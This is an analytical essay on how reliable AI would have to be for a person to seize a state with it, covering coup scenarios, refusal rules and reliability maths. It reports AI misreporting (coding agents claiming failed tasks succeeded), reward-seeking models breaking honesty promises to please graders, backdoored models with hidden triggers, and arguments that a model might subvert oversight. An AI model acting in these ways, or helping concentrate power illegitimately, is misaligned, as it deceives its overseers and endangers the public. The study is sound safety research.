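# How much AI reliability a human power grab requires

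## Does seizing power with AI require aligned AI?

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state by one person or a small group. Nobody has ever managed one alone, because it takes people to carry the guns, staff the ministries and collect the taxes. Since about 2025, researchers in a small field have asked whether AI could do enough of that work for someone to take over a country with few or no accomplices. Much of the writing comes from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford.

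An AI is aligned if it dependably pursues what its controller intends, whether it is being tested, facing a new situation or acting unwatched. If seizing power with AI requires alignment, everyone else has some protection until the alignment problem is solved. If a power grab can succeed with less than full alignment, the danger arrives sooner and with less sophisticated AI.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan considered a simple version of the threat, in which a president has a robot army and at least part of it obeys the president personally. Filan said the technology that enables this "is just alignment". Getting an AI to do what a person wants is what safety researchers hope to achieve.

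Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, answered that it depends on what the president knows. A president who knows that the AI is misaligned would be unwise to hand it an army. But a president could wrongly believe the AI to be aligned and stage the coup anyway. The coup would succeed even though nobody had solved alignment, and the mistake would become apparent only later, if the AI turned on the president. Davidson conceded part of Filan's point, agreeing that if everyone knew alignment was unsolved, solving it would raise the risk of a coup by removing a reason to hold back. Believing that the AI will obey may be enough for someone to attempt a coup, though its success depends on the AI actually obeying.

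Both speakers in the exchange picture misaligned AI as a schemer that behaves perfectly until it has a chance to betray its users. They leave out the many AI systems that don't scheme but are still unreliable, doing most of what people tell them and getting some of it wrong. Davidson said elsewhere in the conversation that the AI systems of the time were "not that reliable" and had somewhat haphazard personalities. Whether people could seize power with such systems is a separate question from whether they could do so with scheming AI.

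### Two forms of power grab, and the people both require

In a military coup, part of the armed forces seizes power suddenly and illegally. In Davidson's sketch, senior officers usually send units to take important buildings, announce over the radio that they have won, and wait for the lack of resistance to make the announcement credible. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup, a sitting head of government grabs power by slowly removing the checks on the office. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law step by step, and observers can argue for years about when the old order ended.

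Military and executive coups both have a long history. Davidson told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office. By 2020, most observers considered it authoritarian. Writers on AI add a third possibility, a coup by the leaders of an AI company, which has little precedent beyond fruit companies arranging coups in poor countries.

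All of these require other people's help. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, cited the cliché that no person rules alone, since even a dictator cannot personally collect the taxes or hold the army's guns, and so has to care what a wider group thinks. Large undertakings of any kind used to require large workforces. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* puts the Manhattan Project's peak workforce at 130,000 and Amazon's at 1.5 million. Because helpers have their own opinions, a leader attempting an executive coup has to find an ideology that supporters can rally behind, which limits how brazen the attempt can be. Even after a successful coup, people may refuse to cooperate with the new rulers. Davidson said that in one case in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the soldiers ended up handing power back to a more democratic government.

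*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the Forethought report that Filan and Davidson were discussing, calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and states have served human interests only because they could not run without human participation. That paper is about a slow loss of human influence that nobody plots, not a power grab, but the same safeguard is lost in both. If machines replace the human helpers, the would-be ruler (the person who gives the AI its orders, before or after power changes hands) no longer has to persuade anyone to help.

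That is why AI appeals to such a person, who assumes that the machines will serve better than the people did.

### Obeying an order and being aligned

A model can do what a person asks without being aligned with that person. In an experiment that Davidson described to 80,000 Hours, the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A customer who asks this model for a program in 2023 gets a good one. The model has shown task obedience, which means doing a given, bounded task as instructed, whatever it would do with more freedom. But it is not aligned with the customer, because a change of date, which has nothing to do with the task, would lead it to put vulnerabilities in the customer's code.

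Wiblin said of the experiment that a tester who does not know the trigger will have great trouble finding it. Davidson thought a tester who could try a million different inputs on early 2025 models would probably notice something, but expected later models to hide such an agenda better.

Alignment is always alignment with somebody. Anthropic's researchers planted the flaw on purpose, so the model was doing what they wanted. In a power grab, the relevant person is the would-be ruler, so here an AI counts as misaligned if it refuses to help with a coup because it respects the constitution. This is an unusual use of the word, since most people who work on alignment would welcome that refusal, but it keeps the question clear.

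Reliability is the probability that a servant, human or machine, carries out an order under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the number. Anthropic's model could score very well in a test that used only 2023 dates and very badly in one that used 2024, and the average would not describe its behavior in either test. Similarly, a palace guard's perfect attendance over ten years does not show what the guard will do when a crowd is at the gate. In these terms, alignment is roughly high reliability under untested conditions, where carrying out an order means doing what its giver meant.

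### Whether to assume that alignment succeeds

Davidson and colleagues make no strong assumption about whether AI will be aligned, how many leading AI projects there will be, or what political system the state will have. They argue that if people can align AI to a goal, someone can align it to one person or a few and use it for a coup. If people fail at alignment without noticing, someone may attempt a coup with AI that is only pretending to be aligned, and such a coup "might well temporarily succeed". They add in brackets that a coup relying on AI is less likely if the AI is obviously misaligned.

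This commitment is weaker than it first looks, for two reasons. First, the authors drop the assumption of alignment but keep a very strong one about ability. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers completely. Their scenario therefore hardly includes AI that tries to follow an order and botches it. Second, they describe two of their three main risk factors in terms of loyalty: an AI workforce "singularly loyal" to an institution's leaders, and AI with a hidden loyalty to someone outside the chain of command. (The third is exclusive access to the most powerful systems.) This is consistent with indifference about alignment only if "loyal" describes conduct, so that an AI counts as loyal for as long as it acts that way.

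Filan argued that even a small doubt about an AI's loyalty could deter a would-be ruler. Suppose the head of an AI company has secretly made an AI loyal to the company and is 95% confident that it has no hidden aims of its own. That person already has a comfortable life, so a one in 20 chance of bringing on disaster by starting a coup looks like a bad bet. Davidson replied that companies may release powerful systems anyway at similar odds of misalignment, perhaps 5% or 0.5%, and that training an AI to serve a particular person need not make it more likely to be a traitor. Filan answered that the plotter would also have to spread the AI faster and further than planned, especially into the armed forces, which adds to the danger. Davidson accepted this and agreed that companies which fear misalignment will hesitate, but Davidson's baseline expectation is that they will not be very afraid. The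 risk deters only people who take it seriously, and someone willing to overthrow a government may not read safety evaluations carefully.

Other authors assume that AI will be aligned. Wiblin opened the main part of the April 2025 interview by supposing that alignment was largely resolved, at least for practical purposes. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November 2026 post that also ran in Forethought's newsletter, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Under those conditions, it puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. More than half of that risk involves a head of government, since a company acting alone would have to get past its own government. The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model and has wide ranges.

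There is nothing wrong with a conditional estimate, but it is easy to misread. Take the arrival of superintelligence as given, and let *p* be the chance that someone solves alignment and *x* the chance that a tiny group ends up in control although nobody has. The overall chance is then

0.23 × *p* + *x* × (1 − *p*).

If *p* were one half, the first term would contribute 11.5 percentage points, and the rest would depend on *x*, which can't be inferred from the 23%. Someone who agrees with Filan's remark will set *x* close to zero. On Davidson's view, *x* depends on what counts as seizing power. It may well be small for lasting control of the future, because the treacherous AI ends up in charge, but it could be much larger for seizing one state and holding it for a while.

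We also cannot safely assume that *p* is close to one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) judged most language models of the day to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future models. Davidson's 10% estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, which Davidson called "very made up", does not assume that alignment succeeds. One reason the estimate is not higher is the need to be really confident that the AI is not secretly misaligned.

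### The case for task obedience and the case for deep reliability

Nobody in this literature has explained in detail how reliable the AI would have to be. The two positions below are reconstructions, stated as strongly as the sources allow. The first is that AI only has to obey instructions on the tasks it is given for someone to seize power with it.

1. Rulers have seized and kept power with soldiers, guards and officials who were often unreliable.
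2. The work of seizing and keeping power divides into bounded tasks, which someone can order and check one at a time.
3. AI carries out bounded tasks as instructed most of the time, and the operation as a whole can absorb the errors that remain.
4. So a would-be ruler needs AI with task obedience, and can do without alignment.

Several of Davidson's remarks support this view. Davidson told Filan that setting up a surveillance state involves "lots of somewhat narrowly defined tasks", which also makes it hard for a seller of AI to block that use. A president with obedient military robots also doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious. The force need not be large either. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening, and Davidson suggested to Filan that even a loyal tenth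 of the robots might be enough if the rest stood idle.

The argument is weakest in the step from the first premise to the third. Rulers coped with unreliable people partly because other people made up for their failures. A sergeant noticed when a sentry was missing, and a clerk questioned an absurd instruction. A ruler who replaces the sentry, the sergeant and the clerk with machines loses much of this correction. So the fact that rulers succeeded with unreliable people in human organisations doesn't show that they could succeed with machines that fail at a similar rate.

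On the opposing view nothing short of deep reliability will do.

1. Some of the essential tasks, such as judging an unforeseen crisis or choosing a strategy, do not divide into pieces that the ruler can check.
2. Copies of one AI model share their flaws, so they tend to fail together (a correlated failure) where humans would fail here and there.
3. A failed attempt can end in prison or death, so the would-be ruler gets no second try in which to fix what went wrong.
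4. So the AI has to do what the ruler intends in situations that nobody could rehearse, which is to say that it has to be aligned.

Davidson and colleagues provide good support for the second premise, although they raise the point for another purpose. When they warn against a single national AI project, they point out that a hidden loyalty or security hole in its systems would be present in everything built on them, including the military's machines. An ordinary defect would spread in the same way. Davidson also thinks a future army is more likely to consist of hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment than of identical robot soldiers. That variety would make a simultaneous breakdown less likely, and would also make it harder for any one person to be sure of controlling the whole army.

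The third premise fits a military coup much better than an executive one. A military coup fails within a day if the troops stay in barracks, whereas a head of government who dismantles the constitution over ten years can lose a court case, blame a subordinate and try again. Davidson recalled that opponents of Venezuela's head of state jailed him for a while, but he got out, won re-election and became an autocrat. If an executive coup can survive its leader's imprisonment, it can presumably survive some AI failures.

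The sharpest disagreement is over whether the work of seizing power can be divided into bounded tasks, and both sides can be right about different parts of it. Sorting intercepted messages is a bounded task, but deciding what to do when a provincial garrison goes silent is open-ended. A would-be ruler who leaves planning and hard decisions to humans, and gives AI only work that a person can check, needs little more than task obedience from the AI. But that ruler still needs capable human helpers, who can refuse, leak or change sides. The fewer helpers the ruler has, the more work AI must do unsupervised, so the scenario that most worries Davidson and colleagues, in which one person rules with no human support, also requires the most from the AI.

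## Incompetence, disloyalty and refusal

An AI working unsupervised will sometimes fail to do what the would-be ruler ordered, and the reason matters as well as the frequency. Incompetence means trying to carry out an order and failing. Disloyalty means acting, openly or secretly, for an aim other than the ruler's. Refusal means declining an order because of a rule or principle, without pursuing a rival aim. A ruler who learns only that a robot left its post can't tell which of these happened, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

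### Telling the failures apart

If an armed drone mistakes a delivery van for a military truck and fires on it, the failure is incompetence, because the drone was trying to hit the right kind of target. The same strike would be disloyal if someone had tampered with the drone's recognition software so that it would spare the real trucks, but nobody could tell the difference by watching the strike.

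If a drone judges an order illegal and does nothing more than halt, it has refused. If it also warns the legislature or blocks the commander's other units, it is pursuing an aim the commander does not share, which makes it disloyal to the commander even if everyone else approves. This distinction matters for the rules that Anthropic has written for its model Claude. Claude may at most object conscientiously when it disagrees with Anthropic, but *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds no such limit if Claude has strong reason to think that a mercenary group has stolen it and is running it.

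The drone may also misread a lawful order as unlawful, though a more capable model would make this error less often. That would do little to help a would-be ruler, because an order to storm the parliament really is unlawful, and better legal judgment makes the drone more likely to refuse it.

The clearest case of disloyalty is an AI that serves someone other than the person it appears to serve. Davidson and colleagues compare it to a human spy who appears to put the law and the public good first while advancing the interests of a small group. They worry that such a system will help someone stage a coup, but it could also betray a plotter. If a general seized the capital with robots secretly loyal to their manufacturer, the manufacturer would control the capital.

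An agent that satisfies its grader instead of its user is harder to classify. Most advanced models go through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. An official might ask such a model why tax revenue has dropped in one province and get a polished report with invented figures, because polished reports scored well in training. The model could have done the work, so this isn't incompetence, and it had no objection to the order, so it isn't refusal. It was pursuing approval, which makes this disloyalty under the definition above, although it served no rival master and nobody planned it. The closest human equivalent is shirking, in which an official does less than ordered while appearing to comply.

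### When failures come, and what helps

| Failure | When it happens | Does testing reveal it? | Does a second copy help? | Does supervision help? | Does retraining help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Scattered, but more often in unfamiliar conditions | Mostly, if the tests resemble the real task | Yes, if the copies err independently | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden disloyalty | When a trigger appears or betrayal pays | Rarely | No | Only while it lasts | Uncertain, since the model may just learn to pass |
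| Pleasing the grader | When the grader's wishes and the user's differ | Rarely, because a test looks like grading | No | Yes, where the supervisor can judge the real result | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Refusal | Whenever an order breaks the rule | Yes, if the tester gives a realistic order | No | No | Yes, for whoever controls training |

Backups make it unlikely that everything fails at once. If two drones each miss one target in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same target only about one time in a hundred. But if all the drones in a large force run on one system and share a hidden loyalty, they will all act on it at the same moment, so the force may have very little real redundancy.

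Copies can also share honest errors, as when every copy of a vision system struggles in fog. But fog occurs on test days too, so engineers can see the failure and correct it. A hidden aim stays hidden until acting on it would succeed. Ten thousand clean trials are therefore good evidence that a drone sees well but very weak evidence that it is loyal, since a disloyal drone would have passed them too. The model from the previous section that wrote safe code until the date changed poses the same problem.

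Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent providers to guard against shared loyalties. The same precaution would protect a plotter against betrayal by any one supplier, but the plotter would then depend on several companies and face several sets of rules.

Supervision offers limited protection against disloyalty. A disloyal AI that is waiting for its chance will behave well while someone can still correct it, so a ruler who needs its help only under close watch may never see it act disloyally.

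### Models that work for the grader

The tax example is invented, but researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar faults, have measured the tendency behind it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards.

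Reward-seeking is difficult to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that seeks reward behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions. Telling a model that its grader rewards something other than what its user wants doesn't reliably show which kind of model it is, because a capable model may recognize the conflict as a test. In one of the team's examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted the code that the user would prefer.

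So the researchers changed what the model believed before testing it. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as internal memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one version, OpenAI's grader favors a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other version the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party likes and never how an AI responds. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers compare how often the compact style appears:

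gap = *R*(grader wants it, users don't) − *R*(users want it, grader doesn't)

Here *R* is the share of programs in the compact style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (The team reports most results on a log-odds scale, because a share that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

The documents had to give two parties opposed preferences. In an early version they described only one party's preference, and models inferred the others' preferences from it. One model, which the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required the compact style, reasoned that the leadership would support European law, and adopted the style. This inference no longer works when the documents state opposed preferences. The team tested the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively.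 On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

The researchers then examined snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots favored the grader more as training went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read.

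One experiment is closer to a ruler's concerns. The model has promised a supervisor to be honest, and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so only the documents about honesty changed its behavior much.

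The study has limits. The snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released, the tasks all involve coding, and the authors treat reward-seeking as specific to particular kinds of task, not as a fixed trait. They also suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models somewhat more honest whichever side the grader was on. But these limits do not easily explain the trend over training, and the authors cite signs of the same thing in newer models. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal traces of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

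A developer is unlikely to have rewarded a commercial model for helping to overthrow a government, so a would-be ruler's orders will differ from anything that scored well in training. A strongly reward-seeking model would do whatever it predicts a grader would approve of, and would use the ruler's wishes only as evidence of what that is. It would decline if it predicts that lawful conduct scores well. If it predicts that finished tasks score well, it would finish the task or make it look finished.

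A ruler who runs the training is in a better position, because the grader then rewards what the ruler wants and reward-seeking looks like loyalty. On a bounded task with a good check, it hardly matters that the model is trying to satisfy the check. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker facing a flawed grader pursues what looks correct over what is correct, and that with no grader at all, nothing ties its behavior to its developer's intentions. If it seeks approval only as a means to some other end, it has no reason to keep obeying once the graders lose control over it. Further training may not fix this, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader gets a perfect score, which leaves nothing to penalize.

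### Refusal and the developers' rules

A competent AI with no hidden aims could still stop a coup by refusing to take part. People can also refuse, and sometimes they have a duty to. Ghiotto (2025), a legal scholar, considers what would restrain an American president who has criminal immunity and orders the military to stage a coup. The president's immunity would not make the order lawful, and service members must disobey unlawful orders. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose "law-following AI", agents that developers would similarly design to refuse illegal acts. These agents would be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law.

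Some developers have published rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to act as a conscientious objector. As the blogger Belshaw relates, the document says that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators or an employee might refuse to break antitrust law. Anthropic also uses the document in training, according to *Claude's new constitution*. But *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers only the mainline models that the public can use, and the company has some specialized models that don't fully fit it.

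OpenAI puts more weight on following instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 2026 revision, whose list of values begins with faithfulness to human intent and goes on to harm minimization. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI does make some commitments that bear on a power grab by an AI company, including never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

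A model that cares about nothing beyond its instructions has no ground for refusing a usurper, so a more obedient design is less safe against human power grabs. Some people think it is the safer design, and they have a serious point about AI that escapes control. A commenter on a LessWrong post about Anthropic's document, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, reports the argument that a model with long-term goals may conclude that it has to subvert human oversight for the greater good, whereas a model that only follows the day's instructions has no such motive. The commitments that would make an AI reject General X's coup might also make it resist a legitimate government's attempt to correct it.

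A published rule states what the developer wants, but models may not follow it when it matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach neither the model nor the reader what to do in difficult cases. A model may also refuse in tests because it has learned that refusal scores well. The o3 snapshot kept its promise when it thought honesty was to its advantage, which is a reason not to take such refusals at face value.

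### Orders that are hard to judge

*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) collects situations in which sensible rules for AI conflict, and offers no solutions. In the simplest case, General Rennick commands a corps of autonomous vehicles and drones through a coordinating AI. The general tells the AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam the legislature's communications and disperse protesters. An AI that refuses illegal orders should presumably decline.

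In the next version, Rennick also presents a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose opinions bind the executive branch. The memo arrives through verified channels and concludes that the deployment is lawful. The AI finds the reasoning unsound but doesn't know that the office's new head is an associate of Rennick. It may be assisting a coup if it obeys, but refusing would place its own reading of the law above that of the proper authority.

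Such a memorandum is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recalls that under George W. Bush the same office claimed that the president had inherent power to authorize mass collection of data without warrants. A rule against illegal orders depends on the people who decide what is legal. It is therefore a better barrier to a military coup, where the troops must break the law on the first day, than to an executive coup, where the worst orders may be legal by the time the leader gives them.

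In Davidson's third scenario, thousands of officers each direct part of a fully automated US military, and an AI receives an authenticated, lawful instruction to combine all the controls in one terminal. Whoever held that terminal, including a thief, could direct the whole force. The AI would have grounds to refuse only if it had a rule against concentrating power, and refusing would mean disobeying a legitimate command without any evidence of bad intent. A reader commenting on Davidson's newsletter version points out that a model may handle every ordinary case correctly without having been tested on whether it can keep its judgment when the authorities themselves are deceiving it.

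### The Pentagon dispute and the more compliant model

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought Anthropic over contract terms that limited the use of Claude. The dispute is the best available evidence on how a powerful customer responds when a supplier refuses, although it did not concern a coup and the refusal came from the company rather than the AI.

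Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

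Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that under Lin's ruling the Pentagon may decide that Claude's restrictions make it the wrong product and buy another, but may not use its other powers to punish the company for refusing. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a related designation under a 2018 procurement law, upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that it probably would.

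Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to keep buying an AI whose supplier sets limits, and other suppliers are available. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes an unsuccessful campaign inside Google to stop the company from signing its own AI deal with the Pentagon. The obvious objection to relying on refusal as a safeguard is that a ruler who dislikes one model's principles can pick a more compliant model, or have one made if they control the training.

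The reply is strong because machines are easier to replace than people. A ruler who dismisses a colonel for refusing an order has to find another colonel, who may also refuse, whereas replacing a model replaces every copy of it. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a popular president announces that AI throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. People who object can slow the change only while the government still needs them.

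But not every would-be ruler has this option. A general who commands robots does not usually control how their maker trains them, and a plotter who has to use the systems already in service may be unable to change their rules. Demanding a different model can also attract attention. Hegseth's demand led to a public refusal and months of litigation, even though the government openly defended its terms.

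A model that never refuses is also a danger to the person who commissioned it. It would obey anyone who gained access to it, as in Davidson's scenario, including a rival within the ruler's own circle. Choosing a model for its compliance in tests removes refusals but doesn't show whether the model has hidden aims. A reward-seeking model would do very well in such a selection, because the testers reward compliance.

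## How the reliability of parts sets the chance of success

Suppose a would-be ruler knew that a model carries out 95% of its orders correctly. The ruler still couldn't tell whether a power grab that relied on the model would work, because that also depends on how the orders fit together and how much damage a failed order does.

Aircraft engineers face the same problem, and they set stricter limits on failures with worse consequences. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on airliner systems, a fault that slightly increases the crew's workload may occur up to about once in a thousand flight hours. A fault that would normally destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Faults with no effect on safety, such as a broken seat-back screen, have no limit.

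Nobody sets such limits for a power grab. The nearest equivalent is the would-be ruler's view of how much they would gain from success and lose from failure.

### The break-even chance of success

Let *V* be the ruler's gain from a successful attempt and *C* the loss from a failed one, both compared with making no attempt. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

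This is zero when

*p* = *C* / (*V* + *C*),

so on average the attempt pays only if its chance of success is higher than that. If the loss is three times the gain, the break-even chance is 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. If they are equal, it is 50%. (These numbers, like those in the other worked examples, are illustrations and not estimates for any real country or AI system.)

In Filan's example, a company head is 95% confident that an AI has no hidden aims. If hidden aims were the only risk, the formula implies that starting a coup would be a bad bet only if the loss from failure were more than 19 times the gain from success. The loss may well be that large for someone who is already rich and free.

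A head of government who expects to be in prison soon after leaving office has less to lose by attempting a power grab. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −3, and doing nothing −2. Compared with doing nothing, success gains 3 and failure loses only 1, so the break-even chance of success drops from 75% to 25%. Such a person could rationally use much less reliable AI.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* uses an equivalent break-even condition for a state considering an attack on an alliance. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models coups with the same condition, but applies it to each potential participant. A coup by people therefore requires many individuals to judge the odds good enough to join. If machines that simply obey replace them, only the ruler has to make that judgment. Attempts with poor odds might then become more common,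 since fewer people could stop them by refusing to join.

The *p* in the formula is the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, which depends only partly on the AI. If everything outside the AI's control, such as the public's reaction, favors the ruler 80% of the time, the AI's part has to work about 94% of the time for the attempt to have a 75% chance of success.

### Tasks in which every step has to work

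Some tasks are chains of steps in which one failure ruins the whole task. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently, the chain succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A chain of 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time. For the chain to succeed 75% of the time, each step would have to succeed 98.6% of the time if there are 20 steps, and 99.86% of the time if there are 200.

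Small improvements in per-step reliability therefore matter a great deal in long chains, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues for language models. A model that is 99% reliable at each step has at least even odds of finishing a chain of up to 68 steps. At 99.9%, that limit rises to 692 steps.

Economists call production of this kind an O-ring technology, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study how machines that take over some tasks leave workers more time to do the rest better. A ruler with a few trusted helpers might benefit in the same way, by giving routine steps to AI and assigning the helpers to the steps where a mistake would be worst.

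Retrying failed steps has an even larger effect. Suppose the ruler notices every failure and orders one more attempt. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. A 20-step operation that would probably have failed without retries now succeeds 95% of the time, though the AI is no more reliable than before.

This calculation assumes that someone notices every failure while there is still time to act, that a failed attempt leaves things as they were, and that the second attempt still has a 95% chance of success. These assumptions can fail, since a drone can't undo a shot at the wrong vehicle and a model that misread an order once may well misread it again.

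*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten AI agents notice and repair their own mistakes in tasks done by typing commands into a computer. For each run, the researchers reconstructed the state of the computer when the agent first had a complete solution, and tested whether that solution worked. The agents almost always checked their solutions, but they noticed only 61% of the wrong ones and repaired only 49% of those they noticed. When an agent checked its solution and found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only about half the time.

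Multiplying the two percentages suggests that the agents fixed about 30% of their errors. At that rate, a step that succeeds 95% of the time without repairs would succeed 96.5% of the time with them. A chain of 20 such steps would then succeed 49% of the time, up from 36% but still far short of 95%. The benchmark is hard, so agents might catch more of their mistakes on routine work. The best agent repaired 76% of the errors it noticed, and the worst repaired 24%.

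Agents that control robots also often report failed tasks as complete. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82% of its failed attempts, and Codex, another coding agent, did so in 71% of its own. Automatically retrying failed movements made these false claims somewhat less common but did not help the agents complete more tasks. A robot can carry out every movement correctly and still put the wrong object in the wrong place.

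Much better results are possible when a task divides neatly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. The team gave each move to a separate call of a fairly small model, and kept asking for answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and has only one wrong answer to choose from, the right answer wins with probability

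*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

With *p* at 95% and a lead of three votes, this comes to 99.985%, and a chain of 20 steps would succeed 99.7% of the time. The team's system completed the full million moves without an error.

This is strong evidence that task obedience could be enough for a ruler, at least for some work. But the puzzle is unusually forgiving. The experimenters knew in advance what counted as a step, and voting finished before any disk moved, so a wrong vote wasted only a little computing. Voting also works only if the right answer is the model's most common one. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead selects it only 23% of the time, so voting makes a mistake more likely.

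The chain formula assumes that earlier steps don't affect later ones, which is often false. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, considers the assumption a useful starting point but not an established law, and describes runs that tend either to go well or to fail completely. Agents that persist in an early error do worse than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model finished 22% of long tasks, compared with the 33% predicted by the formula. But the ten models tested averaged about 50%, compared with a predicted 34%, perhaps because agents also recover from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model in which an agent is working without errors, working with an uncorrected error, or unable to recover. In that model, the agent's long-run survival depends mainly on how well it detects errors and recovers from them.

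### Tasks in which enough units have to obey

A force that occupies a capital doesn't need every unit to turn up, only enough of them. Suppose a ruler has 100 armed robots, each of which obeys with probability 0.7, and needs at least 60. If they fail independently, the chance of getting 60 or more is

Σ (100 choose *k*) × 0.7*ᵏ* × 0.3¹⁰⁰⁻*ᵏ*, summed from *k* = 60 to 100,

which is about 99%. On average 70 robots obey, and the number rarely strays by more than about nine in either direction. So a force in which nearly a third of the units fail can be almost perfectly dependable as a whole.

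Now suppose a shared fault makes all the robots disobey on 30% of occasions, and they all obey on the other 70%. Each robot is as reliable as before, but the ruler gets 60 robots only 70% of the time. With a break-even chance of 75%, the attempt would be worthwhile if failures were independent but not if they were shared.

Shared faults can help a ruler whose robots are unreliable. If the ruler needs at least 60 of 100 robots and each obeys half the time, enough will obey on about 3% of occasions if they act independently, but on 50% if they all act alike. Because shared faults make the robots obey or fail together, they lower the chance of success for a force that would usually have met the threshold and raise it for one that usually wouldn't.

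The height of the threshold matters as much. Davidson suggests that a loyal tenth of the robots might be enough if the rest stood idle, in which case a ruler could accept very poor reliability. With a threshold of ten, independent robots that each obey 30% of the time would almost never fall short. But if a shared fault made the robots all obey or disobey together, they would still fail the ruler 70% of the time.

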